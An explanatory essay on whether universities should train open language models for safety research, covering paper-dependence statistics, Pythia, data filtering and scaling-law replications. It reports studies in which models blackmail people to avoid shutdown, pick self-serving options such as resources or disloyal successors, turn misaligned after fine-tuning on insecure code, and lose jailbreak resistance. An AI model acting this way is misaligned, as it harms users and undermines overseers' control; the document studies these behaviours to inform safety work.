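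Leahy became more cautious as models improved. In 2022 he co-founded Conjecture, an alignment company that kept its research private unless it had a reason to publish. He denied that this was a reversal, since EleutherAI had always decided case by case what to publish and had held back at least two discoveries about capabilities, including chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. He thought that releasing GPT-J might have been a mistake but probably wasn't. Interpretability researchers had used the model, and of the five core members who changed jobs because of EleutherAI, four had gone into alignment.

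In 2023 Leahy and the other signatories of an open letter asked every laboratory to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Leahy warned that companies were building AI into everything while hobbyists around the world ran open-source systems on their own hardware, so that "there will be no shut-off button". Leahy is now US executive director of the campaign group ControlAI, working on policy against the threat from superintelligent AI, according to the group's profile *Connor Leahy*.

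The 2021 argument was about models of GPT-3's size, so Leahy's later worries don't refute it. But it depended on judging such models harmless enough to release, and someone has to judge that again for each new generation of models.

### What researchers need from a model

Researchers can do a good deal with weights alone, but James Landay of Stanford HAI argues that without the training data and code, nobody can properly audit how fairly a model represents different populations or test new architectures at the scale where new behaviour appears. Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI* adds that outsiders also need checkpoints and evaluations to reproduce results or assess a developer's safety claims. Researchers do use this material. A comment under Lambert's consortium proposal on Interconnects lists interpretability researchers among the heaviest users of Ai2's Olmo models.

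In an interview with Turing Post, Lambert made a broader case for open models, calling them "the engine for the next ten years of AI research" because they allow a kind of exploration that companies can't nurture. If that is right, open models will help capabilities research as well as safety research. Academics also have a stake in open models. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Artzi acknowledges that academics are cheering for these models because they are a lifeline for academics' research, including Artzi's own.

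The main objection is that plenty of safety research can be done without a large model, or with one that is already available. Until recently, there was little data on how much safety research fits this description.

### A count of 477 safety contributions

A September 2026 analysis tried to measure how much safety research depends on frontier models. Its author collected 521 papers and blog posts from 2019 to 2025 from three annual reviews of technical AI safety. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, then scored 477 of them from 1 to 4 by how much their main result depended on frontier capability or access. The other 44 had too little evidence to score.

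| Score | Meaning | Example | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The result needed no AI model | Formal definitions of reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted | 59 | 12.4% |
| 2 | Models below the frontier were enough | A defence against unforeseen attacks, tested on Llama 2 7B and two smaller models | 248 | 52.0% |
| 3 | Stronger models helped, but weaker ones also showed the main result | Tests of whether AI agents would blackmail people | 157 | 32.9% |
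| 4 | The result needed a frontier model | OpenAI's work on getting its o1 model to reason about safety rules before answering | 13 | 2.7% |

So 64.4% of the contributions neither needed a frontier model nor gained much from a stronger one. A contribution did not score 4 simply for using a frontier model. The blackmail study, for example, tested Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, which were among the best models at the time. But DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model that the analysis placed below the frontier, blackmailed in 79% of the main scenario's trials, so researchers could have found the behaviour without the best models.

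Highly cited work depended more on model capability. Among the 96 scored papers in the top quarter by citations per year, 7.3% needed a frontier model, stronger models helped another 47.9%, and 44.8% scored 1 or 2. The 7.3% is only seven papers, though, and citations partly reflect how well known the authors are. Papers with at least one contributor from a frontier company made up 36.3% of all papers with known affiliations but 52.0% of the highly cited ones. It is hard to tell whether better models produced more important results or famous companies got more attention for similar ones. Even among the companies' papers, 47.3% scored 1 or 2.

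The differences between subfields are larger, and more useful for deciding what a university should do. All 43 theory papers scored 1 or 2, as did 86.5% of the 104 interpretability papers. Of the papers on evaluations and benchmarks, which test what models do, 62.5% scored 3. Research on control and monitoring develops ways to supervise a model that might be working against its users, and safeguards against sabotage are hard to test on a model too weak to carry it out. This subfield had the largest share of papers that needed the frontier, at 8.9%.

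The share of contributions scoring 1 or 2 fell from 88.0% before 2023 to 61.3% in 2023, after capable chat models had arrived, and has barely changed since. But the scoring compares each paper with the frontier of its own time, and that frontier has advanced. DeepSeek-R1 counted as below the frontier in 2025, yet it was more capable than any model available at the start of 2023. So even if the share stays steady, researchers may be able to work some distance behind the frontier indefinitely and still need better models every year.

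The labels are the weakest part of the analysis. Its author checked ten by hand and agreed with the model on five. The other five differed by one level, and the model gave the higher score in four of them. None of the ten involved a score of 4, so the model's accuracy on the most important category is unknown. A second check, on a random sample of 100 papers, was more reassuring. Instructions deliberately slanted towards finding dependence on the frontier produced a score of 4 for only 5% of the papers, and the normal instructions produced none. The share scoring 3 ranged from 30% to 40% depending on the instructions, so the size of that group is uncertain.

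The dataset also leaves out unpublished work inside companies, where research that needs a frontier model is most likely to be. And it covers only the research that people chose to do, and academics without access to a frontier model will tend to pick questions they can answer without one.

### New models or existing ones

These results weaken one part of the argument for open academic work, but they support the claim that outsiders with modest models can do useful safety research. Of the 330 papers in a comparison of model access, 64.2% used both open-weight and closed models and 25.8% used only open-weight ones, so 90% used at least one open-weight model. Only 1.8% relied entirely on a company's internal models. Among highly cited papers, 72.0% used both kinds and 12.9% used only open-weight models. Researchers seem to do best when they can run the same experiment on many different models.

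But nearly all of this work used existing models, and companies had trained many of them, including Llama and DeepSeek-R1. A researcher who can download one of these does not need a university to spend a year training another of similar ability. EleutherAI came to a similar view of its own role. It had started training large models because researchers had no other way to get hands-on access to something like GPT-3. By its second anniversary, many more groups were training and releasing models, and EleutherAI said it was now free to do the interpretability and alignment research it had wanted the models for.

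The analysis is much less informative about fully open models, because its scores measure capability rather than openness. A paper that compared Pythia's 154 checkpoints and a paper that used only Llama's final weights could both score 2, although only the first needed a developer to publish its training history. So the count is evidence against training a new model just to give researchers a capable one, but not against training one for its data and checkpoints. The case for that depends on individual experiments.

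Existing open models may not always be enough for safety research. If companies stop releasing weights, as Lambert expects many to do when costs rise, these models will fall further behind the systems that safety researchers want to understand.

### What companies let outsiders see

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) describes the information outsiders lack, mainly about the risk that humans lose control of AI systems. Ajeya Cotra, who works at the evaluation group METR, argues that companies' public claims about this risk are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove, and that no company's claims cover all the important questions. Scores on alignment tests don't resolve these questions, because training may only have taught the models to do well on the tests. This lack of information makes it hard for outside scientists to take part in debates about safety standards.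 Their participation matters because a catastrophe would hurt them too, but they stand to gain far less than company staff from moving fast.

Companies are also publishing less. Stanford HAI's *Universities Must Reclaim AI Research for the Public Good* (2025) reports that Google DeepMind no longer gives technical details of its leading models and has introduced six-month embargoes on papers. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, a former OpenAI employee describes an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who comb through drafts for anything unflattering, and says this affects which projects people are willing to start. One anonymous account can't establish how common that is, but if it is common, outside readers can't tell which findings are missing because nobody looked for them.

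Access to closed models can also disappear for reasons that have little to do with research. Landay cites a US Commerce Department order that forced Anthropic to take two of its newest models offline in 2026. An academic in the middle of an experiment can do nothing when a closed model is withdrawn, whereas downloaded weights keep working. Lambert, writing on Interconnects, accuses Anthropic of restricting competitors' access to related technology in the name of safety.

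However, outsiders can already use very good models. *Model access for third parties* estimates that the best public models are likely three to six months behind the best internal ones, and describes current access as not far from equal. Access also varies within companies, and some employees told Transformer that they have little more than academics do. Paid access is often enough for research on how a model behaves.

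*Model access for third parties* also warns that outsiders could soon lose this position, and that a lag of a few months will matter more as AI speeds up research. It roughly estimates that the extra help insiders get from their newer models could grow from a factor of 2 to a factor of 60. If that happens, outsiders will need the companies' own models to keep up, and a university model that is further behind than the public ones would not help.

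Cotra wants companies to publish far more evidence, and outside investigators to go into companies and publish the evidence behind their conclusions, so that readers don't have to trust the investigators' judgement. METR tried to do this in its August 2026 report on an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face. It described its methods but did not publish its prompts or code. Studying a university model could not have shown what happened in that incident, but open projects can help less directly by letting outsiders develop tests that they later apply to company models. The lack of information about companies is therefore a strong argument for transparency and access agreements, but a weaker one for academic training runs.

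### How close to the frontier is close enough

Landay wants universities to build and study "leading-edge systems themselves", rather than small substitutes or someone else's closed model, because universities can plan beyond the next product, publish work for others to check, and study questions that have no commercial value. Stanford HAI's directors add that students learn to develop large models by working in teams that build them, and that universities currently lack the chips, data and software engineers for such teams.

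Landay's aim, taken literally, is out of reach for now. Transformer estimates that training a frontier model in 2025 took more than 100,000 chips, hundreds of millions of dollars of computing and a dedicated team of expensive engineers. Adam Gleave, founder of the safety research group FAR.AI, told Transformer that academic computer science "is not structured to support that".

Lambert's more modest version of the premise, that open models are valuable for research even when they trail the frontier, is much easier to defend. The scores for interpretability and theory support it. A university model is least useful in areas where the newest abilities matter, such as testing whether a model can evade its monitors. Feuer estimates that Marin's Snowball is roughly a year behind the best open-weight models of its size, so a researcher who wants to see a recently discovered ability would do better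 to download one of those.

Some critics object to building more capable models in order to study their problems sooner. They would have safety researchers do the work that goes well at the current scale, design experiments that detect problems faster, and prepare for stronger models as they arrive. They argue that studying a stronger model early gains less than it seems to, because most of the easy first discoveries will still be there a year later, when the model will exist anyway. Going early also has a larger downside than usual, because the project advances capabilities on purpose.

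This objection does not apply to all safety research that happens to make models more useful. One estimate from defenders of such research is that if a tenth of AI researchers worked on safety and ignored such side effects, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1%. Another tenth working directly on capabilities might add about 3%. These figures are guesses, but they explain why someone might worry little about the side effects of alignment work and still oppose scaling up models for the sake of safety.

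How much this objection counts against universities depends on what they are building. GPT-3 already existed, so EleutherAI did not introduce its abilities early, and Marin is also well behind the frontier. Such projects could still speed up other developers by publishing their methods. The objection is stronger against Landay's leading-edge systems, or a consortium that wants to match the best models, because both would be attempts to reach the frontier.

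Waiting is also risky, because companies will not wait, and outsiders who start late may find a problem only after millions of people are using the system that has it. But companies currently release strong open-weight models often enough that the wait is usually short. For now, then, the best reason for a university to train a large model is to control and record how it is made. A university's model is unlikely to be the first with dangerous abilities, so studying them earlier is a poor reason to train one.

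### How findings reach frontier developers

Competing companies find it socially and legally hard to share detailed information in private, so Cotra says they learn about each other's work mainly from publications. Researchers at AI companies have told Cotra that they read other companies' papers and risk reports for help with practical problems such as alignment training and monitoring. They can also use public documents from universities for this purpose.

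Cotra adds that these documents rarely contain enough detail for another company to repeat the work on its own systems. Open laboratories such as Marin publish more of this detail. However, Cotra's evidence is about companies learning from other companies with similar models and problems. A company has less reason to trust a safety result from a model that used a small fraction of the computation its own models use, and it may have to redo the experiment before relying on the result.

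Slow publication and social distance also make it harder for academic results to reach AI companies. Even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, according to Marius Hobbhahn of the safety group Apollo Research. Most researchers avoid this delay by posting papers online first. The social distance may be harder to fix. Transformer describes a safety community whose members often live near one another, share funders and publish on their own forums. When David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked non-academic safety researchers why they don't publish in the usual academic venues, a common answer was that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to. Some academics who study language models complain that newcomers to interpretability keep reinventing existing methods. A useful university result could be public for months before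 the right people at a company notice it.

Incentives may matter more than any of this. Stanford HAI's directors list university work that the whole industry adopted, from early deep learning for speech and images to shared datasets and free software. Companies had a motive to adopt this work because it made their systems better or cheaper to build. They have no such motive to act on a safety finding that would delay a release or require more monitoring, so a company can believe the finding and still not use it. These examples are therefore much better evidence that frontier developers adopt academic advances in capability than that they adopt academic advances in safety.

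## Safety experiments that needed open training data or checkpoints

When training data and checkpoints are open, researchers can change part of the data and retrain a model or, with less compute, compare checkpoints to see when a behaviour appeared. If academic training projects have helped safety in a way that downloaded company models could not, the evidence should come from these two kinds of experiment.

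### Pythia's experiments

Before EleutherAI released the Pythia models in 2023, most research on how models change during training relied on private models. Public model families had few checkpoints. Some BLOOM models had only 8, compared with 154 for Pythia. The Pythia release also includes a tool that reconstructs exactly which text a model was trained on at each step (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, *Pythia*, 2023).

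Biderman and colleagues used this record to study memorisation, which matters because a model that repeats its training text word for word can leak private information. One theory was that models memorise more of the text they read late in training because they have less time to integrate it with what they have already learned. The team gave the models the first 32 tokens of each training sequence and checked whether they produced the next 32 exactly. The rate of memorisation was nearly constant throughout training, so a developer can't protect sensitive text by moving it to a particular point in the run. Biderman and colleagues still suggest putting it at the start, so that the developer can notice a leak while there is time to act on it. The test required knowing the order of the training data, which the weights and an unordered copy of the dataset would not have shown.

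In a second experiment, the researchers resumed training from a checkpoint with 21 billion tokens (7%) of training left, after replacing masculine pronouns with feminine ones in the remaining text. They did this for four model sizes, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. On a test of whether models link occupations to genders, stereotyped answers fell at every size, and the largest model ended up leaning against the stereotypes. The models became only slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. A second bias test gave noisier results.

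Pythia let researchers change only the pronouns in the training data and keep everything else the same, including the order of the data, which may itself affect bias. Comparing two models trained on different datasets would not have isolated the effect of the pronouns, because the datasets would have differed in many other ways.

Later safety work uses the same approach, although neither pronouns nor memorisation is a central concern for people who worry about losing control of AI. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, calls this approach "interpretability across time" and says that it aims to prevent undesirable behaviour from developing, whereas most post-training corrects such behaviour afterwards.

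### Filtering out a hazardous subject

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further until it stops refusing dangerous requests. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) tested whether it helps if the model never learned the dangerous material, using biological threats as the example. The researchers came mainly from EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body.

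Its filter had two stages. A keyword list flagged fewer than 10% of documents, and a small classifier then selected which of those to remove. Filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training. The team trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some on filtered text and some on unfiltered text, all with the architecture of a Pythia model. For one of the filtered models, the team skipped the classifier and removed every document the keywords had flagged.

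The standard multiple-choice test of the subject was easy to game. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also added a harder format, in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance in that format. They showed no loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

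More importantly, this ignorance was hard to reverse with further training. Other researchers can usually undo safeguards added after pretraining within a few hundred steps. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of training on text about the removed subject, more than ten times as long as the best post-training safeguards lasted. Further training on harmless encyclopedia text weakened the main rival safeguard but had no effect on the filtered models.

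Filtering failed when the prompt contained the missing information, because filtered models could use it, as unfiltered ones could. A search tool might therefore supply what filtering had removed. Circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a model's internal processing of a subject, stopped models from using a supplied passage, but no safeguard the team tried survived further training combined with such a passage. Someone with the chips and skill to run 100 steps of further training could run 10,000 without much more difficulty. O'Brien and colleagues think an attacker would have more trouble getting good training data, since the dataset and tests they used cost more than $200,000 to make.

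They also suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge but not for attitudes. Other groups had removed toxic text from training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick into giving harmful answers.

Nobody could have run this experiment with finished weights or through an interface. The team trained its own model instead of using an existing university one, which took a public dataset, public training code and a lot of chip time. A company has all three internally, and Anthropic ran a similar experiment at about the same time. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reported that filtering lowered accuracy on a test of hazardous knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing scores 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's above-chance accuracy.

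Even without EleutherAI, the basic finding that filtering can remove hazardous knowledge with little harm to a model's other abilities would have become public in August 2025. But there would have been no public evidence then on whether this effect lasts through further training, because Chen and colleagues left that question to future work and pointed to O'Brien's paper. O'Brien's team also released its models, and within months another experiment started from one of them.

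### Stories about AI in the training data

Models read a great deal about AI during pretraining, including science fiction about murderous computers and research papers about deceptive ones. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, asked whether this makes them behave worse. Their baseline was the unfiltered model from *Deep Ignorance*. They trained three more models of the same size and design, changing only the text about AI:

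- For the first, they removed documents about AI and about hostile non-human minds, roughly 9% of the pretraining data.
- For the second, they added synthetic documents in which AI systems behave badly, equal to about 1% of the data.
- For the third, they added the same amount about AI systems that behave well under pressure.

Each run took about 20,000 H100 GPU-hours, or $40,000 at an assumed $2 an hour. A well-funded academic group could afford that, but most students could not.

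The team then gave the models 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions. In one scenario, the model is designing its successor and can make the successor loyal either to the developers' goals or to the model's own. The bad option always offers something useful to a system with bad aims, such as more resources or a way to avoid shutdown. The synthetic documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the scenarios. The team wrote no documents for the other 1,503, to test whether any effect would extend to situations the documents didn't cover.

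| Model | Bad choices, situations covered by the documents | Bad choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged data | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra text about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra text about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The last column is more informative because it covers situations the documents did not. Examples of good AI behaviour worked just as well there, so the model had not simply memorised answers. Examples of bad behaviour had no effect there, which makes the evidence that stories about bad AI make models behave badly weaker than the 51% suggests. Removing text about AI helped in both columns, but the filter took out most discussion of AI, favourable or not, so this doesn't establish that the unfavourable text caused the bad behaviour.

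The differences persisted after identical post-training. With an added instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the baseline. Even the model trained on extra bad examples did better than the baseline. Tice and colleagues suggest that a behaviour may be easier to suppress in post-training if the model has already learned a clear representation of it. Average scores on seven tests of general ability fell by 2 to 4 points in the models trained on good examples. The team had the resources for only one run per condition, so it doesn't know how much of these results is due to chance.

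The result with the most practical value depended least on open data, since anyone with the weights of a pretrained model could have produced it. When the researchers added the good documents only in the final 1% of training, the model chose badly 15.2% of the time after post-training, compared with 13.2% when they included the documents throughout. Measuring how ordinary text about AI affects a model, however, required training one without that text.

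Choosing between two written options is also very different from acting, and models of this size can't use tools well enough for realistic tests of sabotage or deception. A follow-up by another team, *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), found that models taught good values from the first token kept their advantage after further training on chemistry texts. But like other models, they lost their resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. The success rate of one jailbreak rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, but was about 2% when the researchers mixed some of the original safety examples into the further training.

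### When OLMo acquires its character traits

*Alignment Pretraining* shows that pretraining affects how a model behaves, but it doesn't show when the relevant traits form. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues at EPFL in Switzerland investigated this in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), using Ai2's checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B. They studied four traits: evil, sycophancy (agreeing with the user even when the user is wrong), rudeness and humour.

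The persona vector method relies on activations, the lists of numbers that a model computes as it processes text. The researchers had the model write first as an evil character and then as a harmless one, averaged the activations for each, and subtracted the harmless average from the evil one. The resulting persona vector is a direction in the space of possible activations. Adding a multiple of it to the model's activations while the model writes makes its answers more evil.

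The team repeated this at 17 points in pretraining. The first usable vectors appeared 0.22% of the way through, and the one for evil reached full strength by about 12 billion tokens. The one for humour had barely formed by the end. Vectors from the early checkpoints also worked on the finished chat model, even though their cosine similarity to the final ones was only about 0.3, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Post-training seems to strengthen or weaken these traits without replacing them.

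The results on Apertus 8B were broadly similar, except that vectors for evil taken from checkpoints before 13 trillion tokens had almost no effect on the chat model. The first available Apertus checkpoint comes 1.4% of the way through pretraining, so it can't confirm the very early start. The team also relied on another AI model to judge how evil or funny an answer was.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that the earliest part of pretraining is the natural place to intervene. But Tice and colleagues found that documents added at the very end did nearly as much good as documents added throughout, so a trait that forms early may still be easy to change later.

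A researcher with only the final weights could have found these vectors but could not have told when in training they appeared. The study needed the checkpoints for that, and it did not use the training data.

Checkpoints from post-training are useful too. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) compares twelve versions of Olmo 3 7B. On one test, the pretrained model gave unsafe answers 39.0% of the time. For the ordinary chat version, this rate fell to 3.0% after training on example conversations, rose after training on pairs of better and worse answers, and ended at 3.9%. Training on pairs was also the stage that most suppressed the evil and sycophantic traits in the EPFL study. It apparently made the model harder to push into an evil role but slightly more likely to answer a dangerous question. Someone with only the finished model could measure its low rate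 of unsafe answers but couldn't tell that the rate had been lower earlier in training.

### Emergent misalignment, which needed only weights

Emergent misalignment, one of the most discussed safety findings of recent years, was discovered without open data. In 2025 researchers used OpenAI's own interface for customising models to train GPT-4o further on examples of insecure code. The model's answers to questions unrelated to code then included wishes to harm people and take over the world.

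*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and on 12 downloadable models with up to 671 billion parameters. Schreiber and Goldstein trained two copies of each model, one on insecure code and one on secure code, and compared how the copies completed 240 unfinished sentences. One sentence began with a betrayal by someone trusted. The copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code completed it with ending the friendship, and the copy trained on insecure code completed it with going after the person with a gun.

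Only two of the 12 models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, showed the effect in both runs. Three more showed it in one run, and the other seven didn't show it at all. On average, the models had learned 93% of the coding task before the wider misbehaviour began, so stopping training early usually avoids it. Schreiber and Goldstein could see this because they saved their own checkpoints during the further training, which anyone with the weights can do. OpenAI's interface gave them no checkpoints for GPT-4o, so they used a much lower learning rate instead, which removed about three quarters of the misbehaviour.

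*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) also reports the effect in two large Qwen models and, through the interface, in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. A university can rent or download everything it needs to study emergent misalignment.

Emergent misalignment is harder to explain without the training data. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identified a pattern of activity inside the model, called the "toxic persona", that pushes it towards misbehaviour. The researchers searched OpenAI's pretraining data for the text that activates this pattern most strongly and found quotations from morally dubious characters. Researchers outside the company can't repeat that search because they don't have access to the data.

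In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues at a university in Bonn looked for similar patterns in four open-weight models and searched a million documents from an open pretraining dataset. They found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. Artificially strengthening a single pattern made well-behaved models misbehave in up to 62% of cases. This is useful confirmation, but OpenAI had given much the same explanation more than a year earlier.

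Finding text that matches a pattern also doesn't prove that the text caused it. A proper test would remove text about villains from the training data and train the model again, as *Deep Ignorance* did with text about biology.

### Whether results at 7 billion parameters carry over

By the 6 × N × D rule, training one of the 6.9-billion-parameter models took about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly 1/22,000 of the estimate for Grok 4. The evidence on whether findings still hold after such a large increase in compute varies by finding.

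In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical text, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, from the training data of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Filtering worked better as the models grew, an encouraging trend within the range tested. At the largest size, removing whole documents left a model about as good at predicting medical text as an unfiltered one trained with 1/30 of the computation. Removing individual tokens instead reduced that fraction to 1/7,000.

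But even their largest model is smaller than those in *Deep Ignorance*. Larger models can also learn more from a few examples, so a small amount of dangerous text that gets past the filter might matter more. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists this as unresolved, along with whether a model could acquire a dangerous ability from harmless text alone. A frontier model that reasons well might be able to work out some of what the filter removed.

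Experiments on small models can miss emergent misalignment. In Schreiber and Goldstein's tests, training on insecure code produced it consistently only in models with more than 200 billion total parameters. A group that studied only 7-billion-parameter models would probably have reported that the training was harmless. The size at which the problem appears also depends on the data. Schreiber and Goldstein cite earlier work in which medical training data produced misbehaviour in about 42% of answers from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, but in at most 9% from an 8-billion-parameter one.

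Pythia reported a similar, though less worrying, result. Models with at least 2.8 billion parameters answered questions better when their training data mentioned the subject more often, but this link appeared only about 45% of the way through training and was largely absent in smaller models.

Open model families let researchers check for such changes, because their members differ in size and little else. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) does this with Olmo 3. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, in this case to judge whether a statement is true. With a million labelled examples, the probe's error was 0.111 on the pretrained 7-billion-parameter model and 0.072 on the 32-billion one. This kind of monitoring therefore worked better on the larger model, but two sizes are too few to forecast how well it would work at the frontier.

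The best evidence that the findings about AI stories carry over comes from a company, Anthropic. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained models, mostly Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on synthetic documents about the principles Claude should follow and on stories about AI behaving admirably. In a fictional test where a model can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The improvement lasted through reinforcement learning, which Tice and colleagues had not tested. Kutasov and colleagues added their documents after ordinary pretraining, so their results support adding them late but don't show whether including them from the start would do more. They caution that they have no systematic evidence on how the method scales.

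In these few cases, positive results from small open models have predicted the behavior of larger models better than negative results have. Marin's 535-billion-parameter model, whose data and training record are public, may help researchers test the negative results at a larger scale. If total parameters are what matters, it is well above the size at which training on insecure code reliably caused misaligned behavior.

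### Whether companies have used the findings

Rathi and Radford write that most frontier developers already do some basic filtering for safety. Fortune reported in *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) that when OpenAI released an open-weight model in August 2025, it said it had filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge out of the pretraining data, reusing filters it already had. OpenAI therefore had such filters before *Deep Ignorance* came out and can't have got the idea from it.

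It is much harder to tell whether any company changed its filters afterwards. Several companies had mentioned filtering, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none gave precise details of what they removed, how much they removed, or how they tested the result. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, who had the original idea for *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that the companies "are incredibly secretive, and don't really tell you anything".

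Kyle O'Brien has since worried that companies are too reassured by filtering. A post in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* says that filtering alone can't make open-weight models safe, citing two weaknesses discussed in the original paper, retraining and information supplied in the prompt. If O'Brien is right, companies have adopted the cheap safeguard and given less attention to the evidence of its limits. Anthropic has developed a related method, GRAM, which is meant to control who can use a model's dual-use knowledge. It has not tested GRAM at frontier scale or applied it to any Claude model.

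Anthropic appears to have adopted training on examples of good behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues say that the company has applied the techniques in their article to every production model from Claude Opus 4.5 onwards. A forum post, *Claude is now alignment pretrained*, welcomed this as Anthropic finally taking up an idea that the post's author and others had promoted for years, and listed *Alignment Pretraining* among the papers behind the idea.

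*Alignment Pretraining* can't have been the reason Anthropic started. Tice and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5 to write their test questions, so Anthropic had already trained that model when they published. The company may have heard about their results informally, or drawn on earlier papers that the post lists, the first of them from 2023. *Alignment Pretraining* may still have helped by giving other developers a public version of the method, with models, data and tests they can inspect.

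The clearest sign that this open research influenced a frontier company is small. Rathi, who is affiliated with both Anthropic and Stanford, and Radford name *Deep Ignorance* as one of the two studies closest to their own, and they set out to improve on its practice of removing whole documents. Whether their work has changed how Anthropic trains Claude is not public.

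## Independent checks on claims about scaling

Some safety precautions depend on forecasts about scaling. Anthropic's first safety policy, from 2023, required new tests for dangerous abilities each time a model's effective computation grew fourfold. Effective computation counts better methods as well as more chips, so a company needs a scaling law to measure it. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed setting limits in terms of loss. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who helped discover scaling laws, describes the proposal in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it had become good enough at understanding and monitoring its models.

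If a safety precaution is timed using a scaling curve and the curve is wrong, the precaution comes too early or too late. The companies that fit these curves also have a commercial interest in that timing. Outsiders have checked the companies' claims by refitting published data, scoring existing models in new ways, and training their own models.

### The Chinchilla formula and its correction

DeepMind's Chinchilla study of 2022, the one that came too late for BLOOM, put numbers into the loss formula. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models and arrived at

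L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" also estimated the best balance between model size and training data in two ways that didn't use the formula. One method compared models of several sizes trained with the same amount of computation. Both methods implied that size and data should grow at about the same rate, which supports the advice of roughly 20 tokens per parameter. The formula implied that models need much more data than that.

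In *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt* (2024), Tamay Besiroglu and three colleagues at Epoch AI tried to reproduce DeepMind's formula. DeepMind had not released its data, so they took it from a graph in DeepMind's paper. Each dot's position showed a model's size and training computation, and its colour showed the loss. They recovered data for about 240 models and found that the published formula fitted it badly.

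The error margins were also far too narrow. DeepMind had estimated that the best model size grows as computation raised to a power between 0.454 and 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would require more than 600,000 training runs, but DeepMind had probably done fewer than 500. One of the Chinchilla researchers then confirmed that the fitting program had stopped before it reached the best fit.

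The table applies both sets of constants to Chinchilla itself, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

| | Published in 2022 | Refitted in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 |
| α | 0.34 | 0.348 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.4 |
| β | 0.28 | 0.366 |
| Predicted loss | 1.937 | 1.974 |
| Best size for the same computation | 32 billion parameters | 73 billion parameters |
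| Best amount of data | 3.0 trillion tokens | 1.3 trillion tokens |

The published constants give a loss of 1.69 + 0.0835 + 0.1632, and the new ones give 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752. The totals differ by only 2%, but the optimal model size under the new constants is close to that of the model DeepMind built, while under the old ones it is less than half that size. (DeepMind's own figure from the formula was about 40 billion parameters, because it used unrounded constants.) If the new constants are right, a developer who used the old ones at this budget would have wasted about a fifth of the computation.

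The gap widens with scale. At 5 × 10^26 FLOP, Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, the old constants give 0.7 trillion parameters and 122 trillion tokens, while the new ones give 2.3 trillion parameters and 36 trillion tokens. Neither answer is reliable this far beyond the data, and the new value of B is very uncertain, with a standard error of about 1,300. The mistake probably did little harm, since the 20-token rule didn't depend on it.

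Epoch AI is a non-profit, not a university, and its check involved no training. University researchers did most of the work to explain a related disagreement. In 2020 Kaplan, then working with OpenAI, and colleagues concluded that a developer with ten times the computation should make the model about five times larger, whereas Chinchilla implied about three times. To find out why the results differed, Tomer Porian, Yair Carmon and colleagues trained a series of small models for *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024). They traced the disagreement to three details of the 2020 study: it left out the computation used by the network's last layer, raised the learning rate too slowly at the start of small runs, and did not tune the training settings separately for each model size. DeepMind had attributed the disagreement to the way the learning rate fell later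 in training, but Porian and colleagues found that this was not essential.

### Sudden jumps in ability

As language models get larger, their loss falls smoothly, but their test scores sometimes jump. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei of Google and colleagues collected many tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the trend from smaller models. If dangerous abilities appear this way, researchers can't foresee them in the next models by testing today's.

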